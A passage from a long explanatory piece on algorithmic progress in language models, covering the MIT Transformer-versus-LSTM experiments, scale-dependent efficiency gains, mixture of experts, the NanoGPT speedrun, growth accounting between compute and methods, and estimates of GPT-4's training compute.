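A Transformer with the older versions of four parts changed since 2017 needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one, although the individual savings from the four changes multiply to 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues compare putting one older part into a modern model to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T. An ablation can therefore make a component look more valuable than it was historically.

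Altogether, the modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM at this small scale. Other studies estimate further gains of about 2 times from mixture-of-experts designs, at most 3 times from better data and about 1.6 times from better tokenizers. Multiplied together, these factors give about 76, which is about 290 times smaller than the 22,000.

### Why the advantage grows with compute

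Gundlach and colleagues then trained both kinds of network at many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 29 million for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from each loss and fitted a power law to the rest:

- Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093
- LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

C is training compute in FLOP. A Transformer with the older parts had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so the changes since 2017 hardly affected how well the design scales. The LSTM has a smaller exponent, so it gains less from each increase in compute.

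To find the saving, set the two losses equal and solve for the Transformer's compute. If the LSTM uses C, the Transformer needs about 4,200 × C^0.72, where 0.72 is 0.067 divided by 0.093. Dividing C by that amount gives the Transformer's advantage:

advantage ≈ C^0.28 / 4,200

Because the remaining exponent is 0.28, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by 10^0.28, or 1.9. If the two exponents were equal, C would drop out of the formula and the advantage would be the same at every scale.

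| LSTM's compute | Transformer's compute for the same loss | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^15 | about 7× |
| 10^18 FLOP | 3.9 × 10^16 | about 26× |
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^18 | about 90× |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.0 × 10^19 | about 340× |

Only the top row lies within the range of the experiments, which reached about 10^17 FLOP. Within that range, the measured advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4.

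Gundlach and colleagues obtained the remaining figures by extrapolating the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. They credited the switch from LSTMs to Transformers with a factor of 352. Dividing compute between parameters and text as Chinchilla did, rather than as the 2020 law advised, gave another factor of 3.7. Everything else gave 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent improvements account for 88 percent of that gain, and the Transformer alone for 72 percent.

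Gundlach and colleagues' total has changed between versions of their paper. Their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gave 6,930, also with close to 90 percent from scale-dependent improvements. The later version gives 3,360, and the earlier estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times as large. They suggest the gap may come from data selection, tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in the exponents.

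Those errors could be large. When they changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent either way, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Agreement with 22,000 to within an order of magnitude is therefore weak support for any particular total. However, in every version of this test, the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction together accounted for most of the gain.

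A better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap, because the team used a single-layer design, excluded later improvements to LSTMs, and found little earlier work on how to scale them. But they trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and longer passages would probably have widened the gap, since Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs do worst far into a passage.

Ho and colleagues tested whether scaling exponents improve over time and judged the effect negligible. But they looked for gradual improvement year by year, so they could easily have missed one large change when the field switched architectures.

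If most of the gain is scale-dependent, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline it is measured against. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use more compute each year but no new methods. Their efficiency advantage grows by 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM but stays at a factor of two when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

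Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, based on an earlier version of the paper, estimates the total gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold with the historical growth in compute, but only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Someone using the newest methods with a small, fixed amount of compute would have seen much slower progress than the large companies did.

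### What the experiments left out

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with no experience of training language models, reached a similar view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimated that changes to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, had improved training efficiency by perhaps 10-fold. A commenter objected that the MIT study had tested only six innovations, while developers had produced more than 40, including several from DeepSeek and from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models.

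The MIT experiments could not measure the benefit of some of these methods, because they tested 128-token passages and the benefit appears only in long ones. While a Transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of every earlier token, and in a long conversation these fill the chip's memory. A 2019 method shared keys and values among the parallel attention operations, which saved memory but reduced quality. DeepSeek's *multi-head latent attention* stores a compressed version instead, and together with an intermediate method it recovered most of the lost quality. Byrnes thinks such methods are very important but could not quantify their contribution.

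Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, is easier to quantify. The commenter put its saving at about twofold, similar to the gain from replacing SGD with AdamW. One of the MIT paper's authors replied that Muon, latent attention and reinforcement learning were important, but that the study covered only 2012 to 2023. That explains why the study left them out, and it also means that the finding of small gains at small scale applies only to that period.

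The commenter also noted that DeepMind's Gopher matched two later families of open models on HellaSwag, a test about everyday scenes, with about a tenth of the compute. No published method explains the difference. Byrnes suspected the training text, because Gopher trained on about 20 times as much text from books. No controlled test supports either explanation, but the example shows that when we compare models from different developers, we can mistake an effect of the training data for an effect of the architecture.

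### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture of experts is the most important change to the Transformer that the MIT group did not test itself. An ordinary, or *dense*, Transformer passes every token through the same per-token network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 256 experts in a layer and sends each token to eight of them, plus an additional expert that processes every token.

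A mixture-of-experts model can store much more in its parameters with almost the same arithmetic per token, because it uses only some of its experts for each token. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained mixture-of-experts and dense models under the same conditions. Their Switch Transformer, which sends each token to one expert, reached a loss of 1.56 with 3.9 billion parameters. A dense Transformer with 738 million parameters reached 1.61 and needed about 50 percent more arithmetic per token. The largest Switch model, with 29.6 billion parameters, did worse than the smaller one, but Tay and colleagues said they had scaled it badly and advised readers not to rely on that result.

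The design requires the chips to hold all the experts in memory, and the router can send too many tokens to a few experts while the others learn little. Much of the engineering in DeepSeek's models went into balancing the load across experts.

Estimates of the gain vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues settled on a factor of two from earlier comparisons. Forethought cites two later studies, one that found 7-fold savings at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20-fold savings at 10^20 FLOP. In both, the savings grew with scale, so the difference in scale cannot explain why the smaller-scale study found the larger saving.

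DeepMind's loss formula suggests that a mixture-of-experts model's proportional saving in compute can grow with the compute budget only if each active parameter becomes equivalent to more parameters in a dense model, for instance because developers use more experts as their budgets increase. Suppose the inactive experts make a model as good as a dense one with twice its active parameters. The model then performs like a dense model trained on the same text with twice the compute, and the formula gives the same twofold saving at every budget.

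A larger estimate would not overturn the MIT result. Replacing the factor of two with seven raises the total to about 11,800, and the Transformer still accounts for 63 percent of it. With a factor of 20, its share would still be a little over half.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best evidence that methods can improve quickly at small scale comes from a public contest. According to a copy of the project's page on Ecosyste.ms, contestants race to train a network to a loss of 3.28 on a set of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The target matches the loss that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reached when he reproduced the smallest GPT-2.

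*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that Karpathy's 2024 version took 45 minutes, and that the record fell to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported that a project by Recursive SI, which uses AI to improve AI, had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. That is 35 times faster than Karpathy's version about two years earlier, with the same chips and the same target.

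The contestants changed nearly every part of the training setup. They adopted the Muon optimizer and rotary position encoding, added connections that skip layers, and rescaled queries and keys before comparing them. They also used lower-precision arithmetic and faster attention code, which shorten the run without making the model learn more from each operation.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) tried to separate these two kinds of gain. It used AI coding agents to estimate the operations behind each record, and found that the fall in operations closely followed the fall in time. Systems work, which makes the same arithmetic run faster, contributed relatively little. The AI-generated estimates are not precise enough to support an exact percentage.

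Byrnes argues that systems work also has a ceiling, because a chip cannot run at more than its full speed. Utilisation at large scale has changed little. The commenter on his post listed figures of 30 percent for a 2019 run on a single chip, 46 percent for Google's PaLM in 2022 and 39 percent for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025. Engineers worked hard over those years, but mainly to keep efficiency from falling as they connected more chips.

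A 35-fold gain is much larger than the gains of less than 10-fold that Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale. The two results cover different periods and use different baselines. The speedrun began in 2024 from a simple reproduction of a 2019 model, and contestants tuned every setting for one target loss, one text collection and one machine. Some of their improvements may not help a larger model or a longer run. Even if only a third of the gain carried over, the rate of improvement would still be faster than the MIT study found for the whole period after the Transformer.

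### Why most changes to the Transformer fail

Researchers have published many supposed improvements to the Transformer, but developers have adopted few. Narang, Fedus and colleagues at Google investigated why in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They rebuilt dozens of modifications in one codebase and compared them with a 223-million-parameter Transformer, using the same text and settings.

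Most of the Transformer modifications the team tested did not meaningfully improve performance. Those that helped were mostly small changes, such as SwiGLU and RMSNorm, or changes that added parameters or running time. Several other helpful changes had originated in the codebase the team used for its tests, which suggests that a method's success can depend on details of the code. The team contacted the inventors of 12 methods, and the six who replied all confirmed that the team's implementation was correct.

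Tay and colleagues extended the comparison to different model sizes, with over 100 models from ten architectures. The table gives the loss at four sizes, from about 16 million to 2–3 billion parameters.

| Architecture | Tiny | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.47 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer, found by automated search | 2.45 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 2.50 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
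| Performer, with attention cost proportional to length | 2.88 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – |

The Evolved Transformer performed best at the smallest size but not at the larger ones, so a researcher who tested only tiny models would have chosen the wrong design. Performer, which approximates attention to avoid computation that grows quadratically with sequence length, hardly improved between its base and large versions. Tay and colleagues concluded that the plain Transformer scaled best, even though it was not always the best at a given size.

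The pattern still holds for newer ideas. Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, compared a modern Transformer with 19 modified versions on 12 benchmarks, using models of 1.2 billion parameters. They also trained the baseline three times from different random starting points to measure how much scores vary by chance.

Only two modifications passed a strict statistical test. One, which gives tokens of below-average relevance a weight of exactly zero, raised average accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. The other raised it by 0.7 points, but training broke down at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. Two techniques from the NanoGPT speedrun, query-key rescaling and a different activation function, each gained about half a point, too little to pass. The study did not tune the settings for each method, so the comparison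 may have been unfair to some.

It also found that loss alone can be an unreliable way to compare architectures. Replacing the softmax with a function that scores each token independently raised the loss by only 2.4 percent but lowered benchmark accuracy by 16 points. Two Transformers of similar design can usually be ranked by loss, but a change to attention itself can damage a model's abilities while barely changing the average loss.

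### State-space, recurrent and hybrid rivals

The quadratic cost of attention has kept interest in recurrence alive. *State-space models* keep a fixed-length state, as an LSTM does, but update it with a linear rule:

new state = a × old state + b × new token

Here a and b are learned matrices. Because the rule is linear, a chip can process separate stretches of a passage at the same time and then join the results. For 1,024 tokens, this takes about ten rounds of joining, while an LSTM needs 1,024 sequential steps. State-space models therefore avoid the LSTM's biggest disadvantage in training, and their computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

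Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, the best-known of these designs, in December 2023. In Mamba, a and b depend on the current token, so the network can keep important tokens and ignore others. They reported that it matched or beat Transformers of the same size, up to about 3 billion parameters. A group led by Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, built a modern successor to it called xLSTM and trained a version with 7 billion parameters in 2025.

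But a fixed-length state cannot hold every detail of a long document, so these models tend to be worse at exact recall, such as copying a number from many pages back. Developers have responded with hybrids, in which most layers need less computation and the rest use full attention. In 2024, AI21's Jamba used attention in one of every eight layers. In 2025, IBM's Granite 4.0 used one attention layer for every nine Mamba layers, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next used full attention in a quarter of its layers. All three are available in mixture-of-experts versions.

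Most layers of MiniMax's M1 model, released in June 2025, used a form of attention that takes less compute than full attention. MiniMax returned to full attention for M2 a few months later because the other form had been weaker at multi-step reasoning. No purely recurrent or state-space model had matched the best Transformers by the end of 2025. The companies with the strongest models in 2026 do not publish their full designs, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models are hybrids.

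### The hardware lottery

In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks lacked suitable hardware for decades, until researchers found that graphics chips made for video games could train them.

The Transformer fits this argument well. It mostly multiplies large matrices, which graphics chips could already do quickly in 2017, while the LSTM's step-by-step updates left much of the chips' capacity unused. Chip makers have since designed their products with Transformers in mind, which makes it harder for other architectures to compete.

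The Transformer's fit with available hardware cannot fully explain its advantage. The MIT experiments measured compute in operations, not time, so the LSTM's slower speed did not count against it. The Transformer still reached the same loss with far fewer operations, and its lead grew with scale. Hardware may have helped it indirectly, because researchers spent years tuning the design that ran fastest and little time working out how to scale LSTMs.

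A better architecture could also be hard to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a new design might do worse than the existing one in small experiments and outperform it only in a very large one. Small groups cannot afford an experiment that large, and a company that can afford it has to risk an expensive run on a design that its chips, code and engineers are not yet suited to.

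## How much of the progress came from more compute and how much from better methods?

The MIT experiments on LSTMs and Transformers measured the effects of individual changes. To divide the whole improvement between compute and methods, researchers use a form of growth accounting, which economists use to split a country's growth between more machines and workers and better ways of using them. By the usual estimates, compute accounts for somewhat more than half of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Under other defensible assumptions, its share ranges from little more than a third to about three quarters.

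### Moving the curve to the left

On a graph of ability against training compute, where each step along the compute axis is a tenfold increase, models trained by one recipe at different sizes lie roughly on a rising line. A better recipe moves the line to the left, because every level of ability now takes less compute. If a given ability takes a third of the compute it did before, efficiency has tripled. A developer who keeps the same compute instead moves straight up to the new line and gets a model that the old recipe could match only with three times the compute, so in that sense the better recipe has tripled the developer's effective compute.

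Since effective compute is compute multiplied by efficiency, compute's share of the gain by logarithms is:

compute's share = log(growth in compute) / [log(growth in compute) + log(gain in efficiency)]

Ability rises by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute, so a logarithmic scale for compute suits the graph. Researchers can estimate the growth in compute by counting operations. The gain in efficiency is much harder to measure, because nobody trains a 2019 recipe at the size of GPT-4 to see how good it would be. Researchers have to extrapolate from the recipe's results at smaller scales.

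### The forerunner: image models

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, avoided much of that inference by holding performance fixed. They retrained later image classifiers from public code and counted the operations each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 classifier. AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1 percent of test images. By 2019, the most efficient design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many operations. Algorithmic efficiency had doubled every 16 months, while Moore's law would have made chips 11 times as efficient over the same period.

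Hernandez and Brown combined the 25-fold improvement in algorithmic efficiency by 2018 with the 300,000-fold growth in compute used by the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018. Together, these increased effective compute 7.5 million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more compute accounts for 80 percent of that growth.

Hernandez and Brown thought their estimate of a 25-fold efficiency gain was too low, because their method cannot count the efficiency gained in making an ability possible for the first time, as AlexNet did. They also found faster progress in translation, where the Transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute.

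The 44-fold gain also depended on small choices. AlexNet had reached 99.6 percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. Stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Retraining every important language model would cost far too much, so *Algorithmic progress in language models* relied on published results. Its researchers, mostly from Epoch AI and MIT, collected loss figures on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, and had enough information to use 231 models. They fitted a version of DeepMind's scaling formula in which better methods act like extra parameters and extra text:

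effective parameters = N × e^(g × years)

effective tokens = D × e^(h × years)

Here N and D are the real quantities, and g and h are yearly rates of improvement estimated by the fit. A model from 2022 then behaves like a larger 2016 model trained on more text. Since compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate g + h.

The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula and kept one that predicted held-out models well. It implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means efficiency grew 2.7-fold per year (1.8-fold to 6.3-fold). Combining the ten best versions gave a halving time of 7.8 months.

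That pace, sustained from 2014 to 2023, gives the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the MIT group later tried to explain. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, training compute accounts for 58 percent of that growth. The researchers warned against trusting the 22,000-fold figure too much, because no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

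They also divided the credit using *Shapley values*, an idea from cooperative game theory. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the factors could have been added. Here the contributions are reductions in predicted perplexity, so the shares need not match the logarithmic ones.

| Step | More parameters and text | Better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
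| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Early text-predicting Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |

The researchers found that scale accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in every step they examined, with a larger share in the later steps. They thought faster growth in compute spending was a more likely explanation for this increase than a slowdown in invention, because their estimated rate of efficiency gains did not clearly fall after the Transformer arrived.

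### One scale for many benchmarks

Loss on old collections of text is a poor guide to whether a model can fix a program or solve a hard physics problem, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measured efficiency with test scores. It used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because no model had taken all the tests, it rated model ability and benchmark difficulty on the same scale, assuming that a model scores 50 percent when the two are equal. Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index in the same way. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 a year.

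They then related ability to training compute F:

ability = k × ln F + b

The slope k measures how much ability a developer gains from more compute, and b measures how good the methods are. When b rises by Δb, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k), and this fall is the leftward shift.

Compute and methods improve together, so a slope fitted to all models at once would mix up their effects. Ho and colleagues instead fitted slopes within families of models that one developer had trained by one recipe. They had usable data for three families, each a generation of Meta's Llama with four models. The average slope was 0.168, so ten times the compute raises ability by about 0.39, or roughly eight months of progress at the frontier. Among the best models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so efficiency improved about sixfold a year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

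By this estimate, better methods alone would raise ability by 0.30 a year, a little over half of the total of 0.55. The remaining 0.25 implies that compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, which agrees with the four- to fivefold growth that Epoch AI measured directly up to 2024.

The sixfold figure depends heavily on the slope. If compute brings less ability than assumed, methods must have contributed more. The Llama 3.1 family has a slope of only 0.12, which gives 20-fold a year, while Llama 2's slope of 0.20 gives fourfold. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was different. They also tried several other approaches:

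| Approach | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|
| Slope from the three Llama families | 6× |
| The same slope, following the models with the best methods | 9× |
| Slope from all models with known compute | 2.7× |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20× |
| Comparing models of similar ability directly | about 10×, with a range of 2× to 400× |

The slope from all models is probably too steep, because later models had both more compute and better methods, and the fit attributes the gains from both to compute. Ho and colleagues therefore preferred the family slopes, though these come from only twelve models.

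### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

Compute's share of the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 depends on how fast methods improved. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times GPT-2's. GPT-2 came out in February 2019 and GPT-4 in March 2023, 4.1 years later. If methods made training three times as efficient each year, the 2024 study's rounded estimate, they contributed a factor of 3^4.1, or about 89. The base-ten logarithm is 4 for compute and 1.95 for methods, so compute's share is 4/5.95, or 67 percent.

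If methods improved by a factor of six each year, they contributed a factor of about 1,500 in total, and compute's share falls to 56 percent. The share is lower still if the comparison starts from GPT-3, which came out 2.8 years before GPT-4.

| Step | Growth in compute | Methods at 3× a year | Compute's share | Methods at 6× a year | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 10,000× | 89× | 67% | 1,500× | 56% |
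| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 67× | 22× | 58% | 150× | 46% |

Compute accounts for a larger share of the progress in the longer step because OpenAI raised training compute about tenfold a year from GPT-2, which took little compute to train, to GPT-3, and only about 4.5-fold a year after that. Whether compute accounts for most of the progress therefore depends on the starting point and the assumed rate of improvement in methods, even when the models and compute estimates are the same.

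Uncertainty about GPT-4's compute has a limited effect on the shares because they depend on logarithms. Epoch AI's estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of 31 at the edges of its uncertainty range. With methods improving threefold a year, compute's share of the longer step would be 56 percent instead of 67 if the estimate were that much too high, and 74 percent if it were that much too low.

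### Why the split is fragile

Threefold and sixfold are central estimates from careful studies, but both are uncertain. An Epoch AI newsletter essay, written by a co-author of both studies, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The writer's best guess, which tries to cover post-training too, is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. If those rates had applied between GPT-2 and GPT-4, compute's share of the progress would be 50 percent at tenfold, 77 percent at twofold and 37 percent at 50-fold.

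These estimates are uncertain partly because developers do not choose their compute at random. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that the 2024 study assumed all laboratories in a given year had equally good methods. In fact, methods differ, and each laboratory decides how much to spend after seeing how its own perform in smaller tests. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes too much of the improvement to data and underestimates progress in methods. If laboratories with better methods scale less, the fit overestimates that progress. Whitfill simulated methods that improve by 45 percent a year. The study's approach estimated 16.5 percent when laboratories with better methods used more data, and 93 percent when they tended to use less.

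It is not known whether the 2024 study's estimate of progress in methods is too high or too low, but Whitfill noticed a sign that it may be too high. Controlled experiments put the data exponent, which sets how quickly loss falls with more text, at about 0.37, while the study found 0.04. The study calculates progress by dividing the yearly fall in loss by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. The study's own figures imply that text became about 2.5 times as effective each year, but with an exponent of 0.37 the yearly gain is only 10 percent.

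Whitfill called this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. For example, the 2024 study's formula has no floor on loss, and a curve without a floor usually needs a smaller exponent. But the researchers got very similar exponents when they added a floor. They attributed this to the range of model sizes in their data, over which shallow and steep curves look similar. The Epoch AI essay describes Whitfill's objection as potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

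The accounting also assumes that a better method moves the whole line to the left by the same distance. If the new line is steeper, as it was for the Transformer in the MIT experiments, the gain depends on where one measures it. Suppose a new method needs a tenth of the old method's compute to match GPT-2 and a thousandth to match GPT-4. Measured at GPT-4, methods contributed 1,000-fold beside compute's 10,000-fold, a share of 43 percent, but measured at GPT-2 they contributed only tenfold, a share of 20 percent. Both calculations are correct, and a Shapley value averages such answers. Ho and colleagues had too few models at very different scales to test whether the slope had changed, so they assumed that it had not.

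"Methods" in these estimates includes the training text. The 2024 study could not separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of better text on how much models learned per token. The Epoch AI essay cites the researcher Beren Millidge for the view that most of the gain comes from data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered, heavily processed and often model-written text, and they buy much of it from specialist companies such as Surge AI, which had revenue of over a billion dollars. Better data would help explain why the measured gains are so large when the networks changed so little. If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have improved a million-fold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two have broadly similar designs.

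Producing some of that better data took compute that researchers may not count. In *distillation*, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the large model's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute. If researchers count only the small model's run, this looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but the small model depended on the large one. Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold gain per year when they left out models they knew to be distilled, and a fivefold gain when they included them. They could not adjust for what companies do not disclose, such as how much model-written text went into training.

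The estimated rate of progress also depends on the reference model. As a check on its main result, the 2024 study compared models that performed about as well as an earlier one. It found that the compute needed to match Megatron-LM (a 2019 model from Nvidia) halved every 14.9 months, compared with 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher. Those are gains of 1.7-fold, 4.1-fold and 3.3-fold a year. Such comparisons can give very inaccurate results when few models are near the reference level. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold monthly gain continued for a year, the total would be 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold.

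Finally, most estimates don't fully account for post-training. The 2024 study deliberately excluded it. The 2025 study captures some of its effect, because post-training raises benchmark scores, but developers publish too little about how much compute post-training uses for anyone to fit a trend. According to the Epoch AI essay, individual post-training techniques have usually improved performance by as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, and early reasoning models made gains equivalent to about a tenfold increase on hard science and mathematics questions. Estimates based only on pretraining therefore probably understate the contribution of better methods, and increasingly so as developers put more work into reinforcement learning.

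Comparing two models trained with similar compute avoids most of the statistics. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions. The Epoch AI essay derives a gain of two- to fivefold a year from this comparison. This is evidence that methods improved quickly, but it counts better data and any help from larger models as improvements in method.

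### What it cost to find the methods

Growth accounting treats compute and methods as separate inputs, but researchers usually need compute to discover a method. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how much they need. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and he wanted to know whether legal limits on compute would slow the discovery of better methods. He listed 36 pretraining innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and, for each one, added up the operations in the experiments of the paper that introduced it.

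| Innovation | Operations in the original experiments | Speed of the hardware (trillion operations a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens (2016) | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| ZeRO, which spreads a model across many chips (2020) | negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention, faster code for attention (2022) | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |

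All the experiments in the Transformer paper together took about 2 percent of GPT-2's training compute. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, because they do the same arithmetic more efficiently and engineers can check them without training a model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware, since a method for linking thousands of chips can't be tested on one machine. Barnett estimated that about half of the innovations would have been possible even if each researcher had been limited to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips.

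Among the innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount used grew 2.5-fold a year. Compute per dollar of chips grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. But compute for the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, so published innovations took less and less compute relative to the models that used them.

Those figures are a lower limit on the compute the researchers used, as Barnett notes. They leave out failed experiments, earlier work that an idea built on, later tests of whether it worked at larger scale, and everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google never published. Because most changes to the Transformer turn out not to help, the failures could easily have used more compute than the successes.

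OpenAI's spending gives an idea of that missing part. Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion it spent on research and development compute in 2024. For GPT-4.5, the largest of those runs, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. At the midpoints of those ranges and the usual price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $430 million, most of what OpenAI spent on final runs that year.

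Not all of the other nine tenths went into finding better methods, and OpenAI's split has probably changed since. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to reach about $9 billion in 2025, and that the company has committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds for 2026.

Counting the compute used for experiments changes these shares. If methods improved sixfold a year, they account for 44 percent of the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and compute accounts for 56 percent. If half of the gain from methods depended on compute for experiments and the other half on researchers' ideas, compute's share would rise to 78 percent. Nobody has measured that fraction, and half is only an illustration, but any fraction above zero would raise compute's share.

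### Can researchers replace experiments?

The missing fraction matters most to people who forecast what happens if AI systems take over AI research. If a company could add a million AI researchers but no new chips, whether its methods improved much faster would depend on how far ideas can substitute for experiments.

Forecasters describe this with a number called the *returns to research*. If doubling the total research effort spent on AI methods to date also doubles training efficiency, the number is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, the number is 2. Above 1, each improvement in AI systems that do research leads to a larger one, and progress speeds up without any new hardware. Some published estimates are above 1 and others are below it. According to the Epoch AI essay, many of them assume that methods improve threefold a year, so a faster rate would raise them. They also assume that the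 improvement came from research effort, or from effort and experiments together. If some of it came from training larger models, which made older ideas such as the Transformer more valuable, the estimates are too high.

Those who think compute is a bottleneck argue that many promising ideas fail at scale. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining at OpenAI, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." If so, extra researchers would produce a longer queue of ideas waiting for large test runs. Some methods may show their value only on large models. Reinforcement learning for reasoning, for example, would probably have achieved little on GPT-2, even if someone had thought of it then.

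However, Barnett's list shows that researchers with modest hardware found many important methods. He also suspects that people with less compute use it more carefully, stop unpromising experiments sooner and look for ideas that need little compute to test. Better training data may be another way round the bottleneck, because writing good practice tasks for reinforcement learning could take more thought than compute. The Epoch AI essay leans towards a strong bottleneck, but gives about a 15 percent chance to something like a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a single year after AI research is automated.

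The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai built capable models with a small fraction of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute. This is weak evidence that ideas can replace experiments, because companies behind the frontier can also learn from published papers, rumours and the outputs of stronger models, as Denain and Wu note. MiniMax did not have to run some experiments because its competitors had already run them. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude.

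## How much compute did GPT-4 take, and how do outsiders know?

The usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 67 times GPT-3's. OpenAI has never confirmed it. Nearly all the inputs to the estimate come from secondhand reports, especially a leak in July 2023, four months after the model's release.

### What OpenAI disclosed

In its March 2023 technical report, OpenAI described GPT-4 as a Transformer trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with human feedback. It cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method. The report's charts of performance against compute set GPT-4's compute to 1, so they show that some smaller models used less than a thousandth as much but give no absolute amounts. According to Thompson (2023), an analyst who keeps a public page of facts about GPT-4, OpenAI's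 chief scientist said two days after the release that the company had been wrong to publish such details in the past.

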